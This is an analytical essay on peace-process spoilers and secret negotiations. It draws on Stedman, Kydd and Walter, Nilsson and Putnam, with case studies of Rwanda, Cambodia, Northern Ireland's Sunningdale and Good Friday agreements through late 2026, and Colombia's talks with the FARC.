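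Stedman concludes that the UN mistook two spoilers in Rwanda for one. Its threat to withdraw worked on Habyarimana, a limited spoiler who feared his own followers, but encouraged the CDR, a total spoiler that wanted the UN gone. In the original journal version of the theory, Stedman (1997) lists conditions for such a threat to work: the target must see withdrawal as a punishment, the custodian must credibly seem indifferent to whether the war ends, and all the parties must be limited spoilers who are equally to blame. In Rwanda the UN did credibly seem indifferent, but the other conditions were not met.

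Mozambique's peace agreement, by contrast, survived. After signing it, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened to boycott the elections and return to war. Stedman classes RENAMO as a limited spoiler, although some people called it the "Khmer Rouge of Africa". The UN met RENAMO's costly demands in 1993 and 1994 and combined this inducement with socialization. RENAMO entered parliamentary politics, accepted defeat in an election and disarmed, which ended a war that had killed 800,000 people.

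The Khmer Rouge signed Cambodia's peace accords in 1991 and soon began breaking them. Some experts thought it was frightened, or that it had a moderate wing worth courting. The UN's representative, Yasushi Akashi, first tried to address its complaints. He refused when he found that it wanted the UN to expel ethnic Vietnamese civilians and dismantle the existing government's entire administration. The UN then used the departing-train strategy, which meant going ahead without the Khmer Rouge. It secured the support of China and Thailand, the movement's former patrons, moved its troops to protect polling, and held elections in May 1993.

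But while the UN watched the Khmer Rouge, the government's police were assaulting and killing members of opposition parties. When the ruling party lost the election, it claimed fraud and organized riots, and some of its officials declared that part of the country was seceding. As in Rwanda, managing one spoiler had drawn attention away from another.

These cases are a good reason for careful diagnosis, but weak evidence that any particular strategy works. Stedman compares five cases, all from the 1990s and all with the UN as the main custodian, and he calls his findings provisional. Rwanda and Mozambique differed in far more than the UN's approach. He thinks a larger force and credible threats might have prevented the genocide in Rwanda, which is plausible but untested.

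### Type or opportunity?

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in 2007 that Stedman had the causation backward. In their view, parties spoil when the balance of power gives them a good chance of gaining more by force, and nearly any party will become greedy if the opportunity is good enough. "The kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler", they wrote, as quoted in *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay on the debate. A custodian should therefore study who has the power to overturn the deal before trying to judge anyone's intentions.

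This advice is practical because troops, money and foreign backing are easier to observe than intentions. Diplomats who knew Habyarimana well couldn't agree on what he wanted. The advice also avoids a circular argument that threatens Stedman's theory, in which an observer calls a group a total spoiler because it wrecked the peace, then says it wrecked the peace because it was a total spoiler.

Opportunity doesn't explain everything, though. In early April 1994 Habyarimana and the CDR faced the same weak UN force, but he gave way while the CDR prepared for mass murder. Greenhill and Major could reply that the two had different prospects, since the accords gave the CDR nothing. But their account also includes a leader's willingness to accept risk, which is a trait of the leader and not of the situation.

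An example with invented numbers shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a party gains 10 points from complete victory and loses 2 by returning to war, whether or not it wins. A limited spoiler values its share under the agreement at 4 points, so it does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 60%. A total spoiler places no value on sharing power, so it does better by fighting if its chance is above 20%. Neither fights if the chance is 10%, and both fight if it is 70%. The spoiler's type affects the decision only between 20% and 60%, where a total spoiler fights and a limited one does not.

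A party's opportunities are probably a better guide than its type to when it will try to break an agreement. Its type is more useful for deciding how to respond, because a concession can satisfy a limited spoiler but not a total one. Stedman already accepts much of Greenhill and Major's case by including the greedy spoiler, whose goals grow when it has little to lose.

### How one attack can end a deal

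Outside spoilers are often too weak to defeat the parties to an agreement, but they may be able to wreck it without defeating them. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremists succeed by making one side doubt the other. In their game-theoretic model, moderates on both sides are trying to make peace, but neither group is sure the other will keep its word. When extremists attack, the victims must judge whether the moderates on the other side could have prevented it. In the model, extremists are therefore more likely to derail the process when the victims believe those moderates are strong.

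To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government is 70% confident that its partner is trustworthy. An attack would get through 80% of the time if the partner is untrustworthy, but only 30% of the time if it is trustworthy and strong, because it would then try to stop the attackers and usually succeed.

In 100 such situations, the partner would be trustworthy in 70, and an attack would occur in 21 of those. The partner would be untrustworthy in the other 30, and an attack would occur in 24 of those. After an attack, the chance that the partner is trustworthy is therefore 21 in 45, so the government's trust falls from 70% to 47%.

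Now suppose a trustworthy partner is weak and fails to stop an attack 70% of the time. There would be 49 attacks under trustworthy partners and still 24 under untrustworthy ones. After an attack, trust would fall only to 67%, because the government expected attacks even when its partner acted in good faith.

If the government needs to be at least 50% confident in a partner to continue, one attack would end its deal with the strong partner, while its deal with the weak partner would survive six attacks in a row and fail at the seventh. If no attack came, trust would rise to 89% for the strong partner but only to 78% for the weak one, because calm is more informative when the partner is strong. The outcome also depends on how confident the government was at the start. A government that was 95% confident in its strong partner would still be 88% confident after an attack.

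The model assumes that the government knows how strong its partner is. In practice, leaders have a reason to plead weakness after an attack, and Israelis never settled whether Yasir Arafat couldn't stop Hamas or wouldn't. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), argue that attacks did particular damage after Arafat's election victory in 1996, because the victory convinced Israelis that he was strong enough to stop them. This fits the model, but the damage could also have a simpler explanation, which is that several bombings close together frightened voters. The model also leaves out the possibility that the other side may keep trusting a weak partner but decide that a promise it can't enforce isn't worth much.

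Kydd and Walter add that the victims often can't see how hard the other side is trying to suppress its extremists, so they judge mainly by whether attacks occur. A sincere crackdown that misses one cell can look the same as no crackdown. A third party that reports what each side is doing would give the victims better evidence.

Even a first contact can provoke spoilers. In 1979 Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, met the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and photographers captured them shaking hands. Three days later, Iranian radicals seized the American embassy staff in Tehran. Kydd and Walter believe the radicals acted to prevent a reconciliation. The United States had also just admitted the deposed shah for medical treatment, so that was probably not their only reason.

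### Does leaving groups out doom a deal?

If outsiders can do this much damage, it seems natural to bring every armed group into the agreement, as many scholars have recommended. *Partial Peace* (Nilsson 2008) was the first study to test this advice statistically. It examined 82 peace agreements from 40 civil conflicts after the Cold War and followed the parties until the end of 2004. Nilsson counted an agreement as failed if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year.

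She expected that leaving some groups out of an agreement would matter less than people thought. Signatories usually know which groups are missing and can guess that those groups will keep fighting. If they sign anyway, they have presumably decided that the deal is worth having despite that.

Her results depend on whether one counts fighting anywhere in the conflict or only among the signatories. When an agreement in a war with several rebel groups left out at least one, the risk of renewed fighting somewhere in the conflict was 84% higher. Groups that hadn't signed were about twice as likely to fight as groups that had. But she found no statistically significant increase in fighting among the signatories. Their estimated risk was 25% lower when the deal excluded a group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

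In one of her examples, the Colombian government made peace with the EPL, a guerrilla group, in 1991. By her measure that peace lasted 13 years, even though the larger FARC and ELN never stopped fighting. In the Philippines, a 1996 agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front held while two other groups fought on.

Nilsson concludes that exclusion does not affect whether signatories keep the peace, which is a stronger claim than her data can support. In her most direct test of whether fighting by excluded groups endangers the signatories' peace, her best estimate is a 4.5% increase in risk. However, the signatories returned to war only 33 times in that sample, and her published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly a 60% reduction in risk to a 170% increase, so the effect might be nil or large. The sample also includes only signed deals. If parties avoid agreements that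 they expect outsiders to destroy, the signed ones will make exclusion look safer than it is.

Her finding fits Kydd and Walter's model better than it first appears to. Nobody in Colombia's government expected the EPL to control the FARC, so a FARC attack gave the government little evidence about whether the EPL was keeping its word. Leaving a group out of an agreement should be much more dangerous when the signatories think one of them is responsible for that group.

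Adding parties can also make an agreement harder to reach. David Cunningham's 2006 study of "veto players", groups that can each keep a war going without the others, found that wars with more of them tend to last longer. One reason is that more parties have to accept the same terms. If each independently has an 80% chance of accepting, two parties will both accept 64% of the time, but five will all accept only 33% of the time. This finding is compatible with Nilsson's, because Cunningham's study covers how long it takes to end a war and Nilsson's covers how long the peace then lasts. Pruitt conceded much the same trade-off when he argued for broader talks at Oslo.

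Negotiators can also include people who have no veto. In a 2012 study, Nilsson found that peace was more likely to last when agreements gave a role to civil society groups, such as religious organizations and trade unions. These groups may help by building support for the deal, but negotiators may also include them mostly where peace is already likely to last.

### Wrecking a deal without violence

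*Peace Building and Spoilers* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) counts nonviolent spoilers, as Wanis-St. John does. Its wider definition covers any group or tactic that aims to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, which includes lawsuits, votes and newspaper campaigns. Spoilers can be governments and diasporas as well as rebels.

The wider definition includes some important cases. In August 2008 the Philippine government was about to sign a territorial agreement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, one of the groups that the 1996 deal had left out. Local politicians who had not seen the text stopped it without violence by going to the Supreme Court, which blocked the signing the day before the ceremony. Some of the Front's commanders went back to war. In October the court ruled the agreement unconstitutional, partly because the government had not consulted the affected communities.

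Legislators can refuse to fund or approve an agreement, though SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, shows that a deal may survive their opposition. The media can make compromise look like treason. A popular Rwandan radio station incited ethnic hatred in the months before the genocide. In Cambodia, the UN set up its own station in December 1992 to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda and persuade voters that their ballots were secret. UN officials in New York had objected that running a station would make the mission look partisan.

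A wide definition of "spoiler" can turn every critic into a saboteur. Newman and Richmond warn that people called spoilers may have reasonable objections to an unfair process and may want to improve it. A court that enforces a duty to consult the public is doing its job. It therefore helps to reserve the word "opponent" for people who argue against a deal, and to ask what they would accept instead. An opponent who wants one clause changed resembles a limited spoiler and may support the deal once it is amended. Someone who would reject any agreement with the other side will respond to each amendment with another demand.

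A foreign partner also learns different things from peaceful opposition than from an attack. When a court or parliament publicly blocks a deal, the partner can see who blocked it and that the leader lost. It may still trust the leader, but it will be less sure that the leader can carry out a deal.

### Where an informal deal is most exposed

Informal deals between parties that are not at war will rarely face spoilers in Stedman's strict sense. The reasoning about trust still applies, because any visible breach, violent or not, gives the other side evidence about whether it can trust its partner.

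Protests from an excluded faction should do the least damage when both sides saw them coming and neither believed the other could control that faction. A breach from inside a signatory's own organization is much more dangerous, especially if its leaders are known for tight control, because the partner will assume they allowed it. Secrecy makes such breaches more likely, since subordinates who don't know about an agreement can break it by accident. It also makes it harder for their leaders to explain publicly what went wrong.

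A signatory that wants to escape an agreement will probably behave like an inside spoiler, complying just enough to keep the other side committed. Vague or unwritten terms make this easy. An informal deal is therefore most likely to collapse after an ambiguous breach by a partner everyone believes is in control, when trust is already low and no third party can find out what happened.

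## How did Northern Ireland's agreement survive its opponents?

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 survived several ambiguous breaches of this kind and a bombing by people who wanted to destroy it. It ended most of the violence in a thirty-year conflict in Northern Ireland between unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want to join the Republic of Ireland. Seamus Mallon, a nationalist politician, called it "Sunningdale for slow learners", referring to the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973, a similar deal that collapsed after its government had spent less than five months in office.

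The Oslo talks were both secret and narrow, so it is hard to tell which did more damage. Comparing Sunningdale with the 1998 agreement helps answer that question. The Sunningdale talks were also narrow, but the public knew about them. The 1998 agreement followed years of secret contacts, which the participants used to bring more groups in.

### How a strike brought down Sunningdale

In 1972 the British government abolished Northern Ireland's unionist-dominated parliament at Stormont, in Belfast, and began ruling directly from London. It offered to restore self-government if unionists and nationalists governed together and accepted a formal link with the Republic. Parties that supported this plan won 52 of the 78 seats in a new assembly in June 1973, but most of the unionists elected, 26 of 50, opposed it, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

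The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) and the nonsectarian Alliance Party agreed to form a power-sharing executive. In December their leaders met the British and Irish governments at Sunningdale, in England, to settle the link with the Republic. The British government had at first proposed to include unionist opponents of power-sharing, but it left them out of the negotiations. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule, and the loyalist paramilitaries, who were fighting to keep it, took no part either.

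The conference agreed to create a Council of Ireland, with seven ministers from each part of the island. According to the text in CAIN's *The Sunningdale Agreement* (1973), they could act only unanimously, so unionist ministers could have blocked any decision. Melaugh's *The Sunningdale Agreement* records that civil servants later recommended that the council control only tourism, conservation and some aspects of animal health. Many unionists still saw the council as the first step to Irish unity. An SDLP politician encouraged this view in January 1974 by calling it "the vehicle that would trundle unionists into a united Ireland".

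The conference had also left the central disagreement unresolved. Its communiqué set out each side's position on Northern Ireland's status and put off the formal signing to a later conference, which never took place. The Irish government declared that the status could not change without the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland. But an opponent of the deal challenged this declaration in court, and the High Court in Dublin ruled that it was "no more than a statement of policy".

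The executive took office on January 1, 1974. Three days later the UUP's ruling council rejected the Council of Ireland by 427 votes to 374. Brian Faulkner then resigned as party leader but remained head of the executive. In a British general election at the end of February, unionists opposed to Sunningdale won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats and 51% of the vote, while unionists who supported it won 13%. Even so, the assembly elected in 1973 stayed in place.

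On May 14 the assembly rejected a motion condemning the deal, and that evening the Ulster Workers' Council, a loyalist group, announced a general strike. Protestant workers in the power stations cut the electricity supply. The Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group, blocked roads to stop people getting to work. Ministers expected the strike to lose support, but a march back to work drew only 250 people. On May 25 Prime Minister Harold Wilson went on television and talked of people "sponging on Westminster", which unionists in general took as an insult. Three days later, with the power supply about to fail, Faulkner asked the British government to talk to the strikers. When it refused, he and his unionist colleagues resigned, and the executive collapsed.

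*Introduction* (McCann and McGrattan, 2017), the opening chapter of a book on Sunningdale, recounts how the participants blamed each other. Basil McIvor, one of Faulkner's allies, thought the SDLP's John Hume had wrecked power-sharing by insisting on the council. The SDLP's Paddy Devlin blamed the British for not facing down the strikers. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible, complained that the SDLP gave way too late. The party's assembly members voted 11 to 8 to postpone most of the council, but only a week into the strike, when the concession looked like a victory for the strikers.

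Devlin may have overestimated what the army could do, since Rees later said the strikers could supply more fuel and electricity than the government could. Melaugh argues in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* that the strike succeeded mainly because it drew on a deep sense of alienation among Protestants. Most other loyalist strikes, before and after, achieved little. The February election had already shown how few unionists supported the deal.

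### Secret contacts with the IRA

For most of the conflict, British governments said they would not negotiate with the IRA, but some secretly did. Brendan Duddy, a businessman from Derry, carried messages between the two sides on and off from 1972 to 1993. *Together in the middle* (Ó Dochartaigh, 2011), which draws on Duddy's private papers, concludes that this backchannel made each side more predictable to the other, and that it laid a foundation of "extremely limited trust" by providing information and helping the two sides understand each other. Working together to keep the secret also built some trust, even when the talks made no progress. The negotiators also began to argue for concessions within their own organizations. Duddy helped by massaging the messages he carried, according to The Irish Times' *Fake it till you make it*.

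In 1991 a British intelligence officer reopened the channel, and only Prime Minister John Major and a handful of senior officials knew about it. The Conversation's *Good Friday Agreement* describes how the IRA used it to offer a ceasefire in early 1993. The IRA had expected the British to agree to talks, but they did not, and in November The Observer newspaper exposed the contacts. John Chilcot, the senior official involved, feared that Parliament would demand his minister's resignation, but most members were relieved that somebody was talking.

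Within weeks of the leak, the British and Irish governments issued the Downing Street Declaration. In it Britain acknowledged for the first time that the Irish people had a right to self-determination, subject to the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland. The leak seems to have helped, although exposure is usually the main danger to secret talks. There was no deal yet for opponents to attack, so the leak revealed only that the two sides had been in contact.

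A second route ran through a chain of intermediaries. Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political wing, Sinn Féin, talked to Hume, who talked to Irish officials, who talked to British officials. Pruitt points out that all these people had ordinary reasons to meet. Reporters knew about some of the conversations but did not realize that messages were passing between Adams and British officials. This route stayed open after The Observer's report ended Duddy's role.

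Pruitt values long chains of intermediaries because they protect politicians at both ends, though he admits that they can distort messages. Ó Dochartaigh thinks Duddy's channel built trust partly because it was short and directly involved the people in charge. Both could be right, since a leader may need deniability at one stage and a reliable answer at another. The two routes operated at the same time, so it is hard to say which contributed more.

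### From secret contacts to open talks

The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and the main loyalist groups soon followed. The British government then insisted that the IRA start giving up its weapons before Sinn Féin could join any talks. The IRA refused, and the process stalled. The two governments asked a panel led by George Mitchell, a former US senator, to find a way out. The panel concluded that the IRA would never disarm first. In January 1996 it proposed that every party should instead accept six commitments, now called the Mitchell Principles:

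- to settle political issues only by democratic and peaceful means
- to work for the total disarmament of all paramilitary groups
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament
- to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose its use by others
- to abide by any agreement reached, and to try to change it only peacefully
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and to take steps to prevent them

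Disarmament thus became something parties promised to do later. The IRA broke its ceasefire that February with a large bomb in London, and the governments kept Sinn Féin out of the talks until the IRA restored the ceasefire in July 1997. They also enforced the rules during the talks, suspending Sinn Féin for about two weeks in early 1998 after the police blamed the IRA for two killings.

The other parties had started talks without Sinn Féin in June 1996, after an election designed to give seats to small parties, including those linked to loyalist paramilitaries. Decisions required "sufficient consensus", which meant a majority of the unionist side, of the nationalist side and of all delegates, plus the agreement of both governments on most matters. In theory, the UUP and the SDLP could make a deal even if the more radical party on each side refused.

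The hardline Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), led by Ian Paisley, walked out of the talks when Sinn Féin joined. James Steinberg, a diplomat closely involved in the negotiations, writes in *The Good Friday Agreement* (2019) that Mitchell later said an agreement might have been impossible if the DUP had stayed. The talks were broad, but they succeeded partly because the largest unionist opponent was absent. Unlike the unionists left out of Sunningdale, the DUP had chosen to stay away.

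The formal sessions consisted mostly of speeches. The parties seldom dealt with each other directly, and the British carried messages between Sinn Féin and the UUP until the end. Mitchell set a deadline of April 9, 1998. Days before it, a draft that provided for strong cross-border bodies almost ended the talks. The Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern, accepted weaker ones against his aides' advice. His government also agreed to ask voters to remove the claim to Northern Ireland from the Irish constitution. Both concessions were on the issues that had hurt Faulkner most.

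The UUP's leader, David Trimble, was still worried about the IRA's weapons. The new British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave him a letter of assurance, and President Bill Clinton telephoned him. Trimble accepted the agreement on April 10, Good Friday. It set up a new assembly and an executive with seats for all the larger parties, promised the early release of paramilitary prisoners, and left police reform to a commission.

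### The two referendums

Both parts of Ireland held referendums on May 22, 1998. In Northern Ireland, 71% voted for the agreement, on a turnout of 81%. In the Republic, 94% voted to change the constitution, on a turnout of 56%.

Steinberg reports that virtually all nationalists in Northern Ireland voted yes but only about half of unionists did. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If nationalists cast 40% of the votes and 97% of them voted yes, then about 54% of everyone else must have voted yes too. That was a narrow margin, but in February 1974 only about one in five unionist votes had gone to supporters of Sunningdale. The comparison is rough because the 1974 vote was a general election, not a referendum.

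### Omagh and the IRA's weapons

On August 15, 1998, a car bomb killed 29 people in Omagh. The Real IRA, a small group that had split from the IRA over the peace process, had planted it. Adams condemned the attack without qualification, which Sinn Féin had avoided doing after IRA attacks. The British and Irish parliaments quickly passed tougher anti-terrorism laws. The Real IRA soon declared a ceasefire, though it later resumed its attacks. Pruitt writes that the IRA hounded the group's leaders into exile. In September, Trimble and Adams held their first direct meeting.

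In Kydd and Walter's model, an attack does the most damage when its victims think the other side's moderates could have prevented it. Many unionists thought the IRA was powerful, but the bombers had publicly broken with it and Sinn Féin had sided with the victims, so the attack was weak evidence that Sinn Féin was cheating. The dead included both Catholics and Protestants, which probably made it harder for either community to blame the other.

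The dispute over weapons did more damage than the bomb. Under the agreement, parties were to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums, but it did not provide for removing Sinn Féin from government if the IRA kept its weapons. Trimble relied on Blair's letter for that, and Sinn Féin had not agreed to the letter. This side assurance had helped one party to sign but left the two sides with different ideas of what they had agreed.

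Trimble refused to form an executive until late November 1999, when his party council voted by 58% to 42% to enter government first and wait for the IRA to disarm. The executive took power in December, but the IRA gave up no weapons, and the British government suspended the executive in February 2000. Britain restored it in May, after the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably beyond use". The IRA let two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps, and began to destroy weapons in October 2001.

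An independent commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, verified the disposal of the IRA's weapons. Commission members watched the IRA put the weapons out of use at secret sites and reported to the two governments. In September 2005 they announced that the IRA had disposed of its entire arsenal and that the quantities matched the security forces' estimates. A Methodist minister, Harold Good, and a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, watched the final stage. Reid had helped to start the peace process in the 1980s by persuading Hume and Adams to talk.

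The commission did not publish an inventory or photographs. Paisley had demanded photographs, but the IRA had refused because it thought they were meant to humiliate it. Secrecy made it easier for the IRA to comply but harder for unionists to be sure that it had. Steinberg considers the commission critical to disarmament. This is plausible because the IRA was unlikely to hand its weapons to the British army.

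### How the DUP went from opponent to governing party

By then the executive had been suspended again. In October 2002 the police raided Sinn Féin's offices at Stormont looking for an IRA spy ring, unionists threatened to walk out, and the British government resumed direct rule. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, and one of the accused admitted he had been working for British intelligence. The public never got a clear answer about who had broken the rules. A year after the raid, voters made the DUP the largest unionist party and Sinn Féin the largest nationalist party, displacing the moderates who had led the first executive.

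In October 2006 the two governments brought the parties to St Andrews, in Scotland. Under the agreement that followed, Sinn Féin would support the police and the courts, and the DUP would share power with Sinn Féin. In May 2007 Paisley became first minister, with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy.

The DUP had several reasons to accept power-sharing. The IRA had disarmed and ended its campaign. The DUP would now lead the government instead of serving under Trimble. The British and Irish governments had also warned that they would manage Northern Ireland in closer partnership if the parties failed to agree. These developments came so close together that nobody can say which was decisive.

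St Andrews also changed how the top two ministers took office. Under the 1998 rules the assembly elected them jointly, so DUP members would have had to vote for McGuinness. St Andrews instead let each party nominate its own minister. According to Coakley (2010), in *Implementation Issues and the Pursuit of a Settlement in Northern Ireland*, the parties had agreed that the largest party in the larger community bloc would nominate the first minister. But the legislation gave this right to the largest party overall, a change that hardly anyone reported. Coakley warned that unionists would react badly if Sinn Féin ever gained that right.

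Sinn Féin qualified for the post of first minister in May 2022. Under the formula agreed at St Andrews, the post would still have gone to the DUP, because unionists held 37 seats and nationalists 35. The DUP had already pulled out of the executive that February in protest at the post-Brexit checks that Britain and the European Union had agreed to place on goods from Great Britain. It then refused to nominate a deputy first minister, and without one there could be no executive. The DUP returned in February 2024 after the British government promised to reduce the checks, and Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill became first minister.

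A scandal over an energy subsidy had already shut down the executive from 2017 to 2020. In all, Northern Ireland has lacked a working power-sharing executive for almost ten of the 27 years since December 1999.

### The position in late 2026

The executive still existed in late November 2026, but it had no agreed budget. Departments were running on 95% of the previous year's spending and in January could lose their legal authority to spend, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026). The British minister responsible, Chris Bryant, said he was "very, very close" to setting a budget himself.

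The decades-old dispute over a Protestant parade at Drumcree also resumed. In one poll, 49% of unionists wanted the DUP's deputy first minister to resign to remove O'Neill, and 43% did not. The DUP said it would attend meetings of the council that links ministers north and south, as the law requires, but would do no business there. This is the minimal compliance that Stedman describes in inside spoilers, though without the violence his definition requires.

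The DUP's leaders nevertheless seemed unwilling to bring the executive down. They did not want voters to blame them for a collapse in the assembly election due in 2027, according to an Irish Times analysis quoted in WorldbyStorm's *Collapsing Stormont* (2026). The SDLP has proposed that if a party refuses to nominate a first or deputy first minister, the next eligible party should do so (4ni, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026).

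Coakley distinguishes agreements whose main provisions work continuously from those implemented enough to prevent a return to war. The Good Friday Agreement is a success only by the second standard. He adds that some steps, such as the release of prisoners and the disposal of weapons, cannot be undone. These remain in place even when the executive collapses.

### Which explanations hold up?

Too much changed between 1973 and 1998 for a comparison of the two agreements to show how much each cause contributed. But the details and order of events rule out some simple explanations.

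Sunningdale is good evidence that even a public deal can fail for lack of support. Newspapers covered the talks and anyone could read the communiqué, but the executive still fell within months. Narrow participation explains the failure better than secrecy does, and it fits Pruitt's argument for a broad central coalition.

The DUP opposed both agreements and helped to write neither, though, so inclusion here mainly means that the armed groups took part in 1998. The UDA had run roadblocks in 1974, but its political party supported the 1998 agreement, so the DUP had to oppose it without the UDA's paramilitary support. Inclusion may not have caused this change by itself, because the paramilitaries had already begun to doubt that violence was working.

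The effect of public approval is even harder to isolate, because a referendum measures existing support as well as conferring a mandate. The 1998 referendum gave the agreement's supporters a mandate, whereas the election of February 1974 had given one to Sunningdale's opponents. If the British government had held a referendum on Sunningdale, most unionists would probably have voted no, and the deal might have collapsed sooner.

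A third agreement, the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985, helps to test whether two committed governments were enough. Britain and Ireland signed it with little consultation of unionists, who protested furiously because it gave Dublin a say in Northern Ireland's affairs. The agreement survived because it did not need unionists' cooperation, but Coakley notes that the IRA's campaign continued and no power-sharing executive emerged. So the two governments were able to keep their own arrangement going against local opposition, but they could not end the violence or make the parties govern together.

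Outside verification came too late to explain why the agreement survived its first three years. It could help explain why the DUP joined in 2007, though the party's election victory explains that equally well.

Military stalemate and war-weariness probably explain much of the IRA's change of course. British officials and IRA leaders each doubted that their own side could win. Steinberg is cautious about stalemate as an explanation because the IRA resumed bombing in 1996, apparently to strengthen its position in the talks. A stalemate between the IRA and the British army also can't explain why unionists, who had brought down Sunningdale, changed their minds.

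The alternatives to a deal had become worse for unionists. In 1974 those who rejected power-sharing got direct rule from London, which many of them could accept. After 1985 direct rule came with a role for Dublin. Reg Empey, a UUP negotiator, said that unionists had been suffering "death by a thousand cuts". They were also losing their majority. Unionist parties' share of the vote fell from 62% in 1973 to about 43% in 2022, according to *Unionists shouldn't pick a fight they can't win* (Kane, 2023). Rules that stop a majority from governing alone look more attractive to a group that expects to become a minority.

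Steinberg argues that unionists signed because they thought time was against them, and republicans because they hoped to win a united Ireland at the ballot box. These expectations could have created a commitment problem, since the growing side might later have broken its promises. The agreement reduced that danger because several promises were carried out through laws, constitutional changes and the destruction of weapons. The promises that relied on the parties' continued cooperation have broken down repeatedly, and each time the British and Irish governments brought the parties back to negotiate. Two rival powers with an informal deal have no higher authority to bring them back to the table.

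## What happens when a deal must win approval at home?

Leaders negotiating a deal bargain with each other and, at the same time, with people at home who can block it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. Brian Faulkner wanted to carry out the Sunningdale Agreement in Northern Ireland but couldn't, because most unionists rejected it. In October 2016, Colombian voters rejected a peace agreement that had taken years to negotiate, and less than two months later the country had a different one.

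### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam pictures a leader negotiating at two tables, one with the other side's leader and one at home with the legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters whose consent the deal needs. He calls the agreements that would win approval at home a side's "win-set". Two sides can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. Each home audience can only accept or reject the deal, because any change has to go back to the other side.

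Ratification can fail without a vote. In Putnam's example, a government in debt agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund, but the country's unions refuse to cooperate.

People who would lose little without a deal are the hardest to satisfy, so a country comfortable with things as they are will accept fewer agreements than one desperate for change.

Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is choosing to cheat, which each side fears the other will do when there is a commitment problem. Involuntary defection is being unable to deliver because people at home won't approve the deal or carry it out. The two need different remedies, since a threatened penalty may deter cheating but doesn't help a leader who lacks the votes. They can also be hard to tell apart, because a leader who wants to escape a deal can blame parliament.

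He thinks the second danger gets too little attention, and his main example is an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. The deal had no safeguards against cheating. The Germans and Japanese did their part more than six months before Carter acted, so he could easily have reneged, but in 1979 he ordered a gradual end to price controls. The other leaders had worried much more about whether he could deliver than about whether he would cheat. Carter had persuaded the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that ending the controls at once was politically impossible but that he could do it by 1981.

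Each government at Bonn also contained a faction that already wanted the policy that the other governments were asking for. That probably explains much of the summit's success, and it makes Bonn a poor guide to deals that no faction at home already wanted.

### How secrecy can produce a deal that won't pass

A deal can fail even when nobody cheats. In an invented example, every possible deal between countries A and B falls on a scale from 0, A's favorite outcome, to 100, B's favorite. A's parliament will approve anything up to 60. B's negotiator believes that B's parliament will approve anything from 40 upward, so any deal between 40 and 60 looks safe.

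The real minimum that B's parliament will accept is 50, but B's negotiator doesn't know this because the talks are secret and he has consulted only a few colleagues. A's negotiator senses that he will accept less and pushes him down to 45. B's parliament then rejects the deal, although both parliaments would have approved anything from 50 to 60.

The two sides could try again at 55. But A's legislators have now seen B's negotiator accept 45, and they may feel cheated by anything above 48. If so, the failed attempt has left no deal that both parliaments would pass, though one existed at the start.

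Open talks would have revealed the true minimum, but they might also have changed it. Putnam points out that publicity tends to draw in groups that care less about losing the deal, and he gives this as one reason most diplomats value secrecy. If those groups had pushed B's minimum up to 58 and A's maximum down to 55, no agreement would have been possible. In the example, secrecy makes the two sides more likely to sign a deal, but it also makes the signed deal more likely to fail.

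Negotiators can't solve this just by being honest about the opposition they face at home. They all have a reason to exaggerate it, so each side learns to discount the other's warnings, including the accurate ones.

### Colombia's secret talks and open agenda

By 2010 the Colombian government had been fighting the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, for more than four decades. Their last peace talks, from 1999 to 2002, were held publicly in Colombia. The FARC brought an agenda of 12 issues and 48 sub-issues, and the two sides never got past arguing over it. Voters then elected Álvaro Uribe, who promised to restore order, mostly by force. His army weakened the FARC badly but could not defeat it. Juan Manuel Santos, who had been Uribe's defense minister, succeeded him in August 2010 and quickly looked for a way to talk to the FARC.

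According to *Made in Havana* (Segura and Mechoulan, 2017), a backchannel already existed through Henry Acosta, an economist who had carried messages between the Colombian government and the FARC for years, even under Uribe. Envoys from the two sides met four times in 2011, near the Venezuelan border and on a Venezuelan island. In November the army killed the FARC's leader, Alfonso Cano. Two days later the FARC sent word that everything agreed so far still stood.

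Secret exploratory talks began in Havana in February 2012, with Cuban and Norwegian diplomats present. The negotiators almost never left their houses. They could not bring computers or recorders, so they took notes on a blackboard. At first, even Colombia's ambassador to Cuba did not know they were there. In August they agreed on a six-item agenda: rural development, political participation, ending the conflict, illegal drugs, victims' rights, and how to implement, verify and endorse a final agreement.

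In *Designing peace*, Nylander, Sandberg and Tvedt (2018) argue that the two sides could agree on so short a list only because they negotiated in secret. Nylander represented Norway at the talks, so he was judging a process he had helped to run. Still, the earlier public talks failed over their agenda, which is good evidence for the argument.

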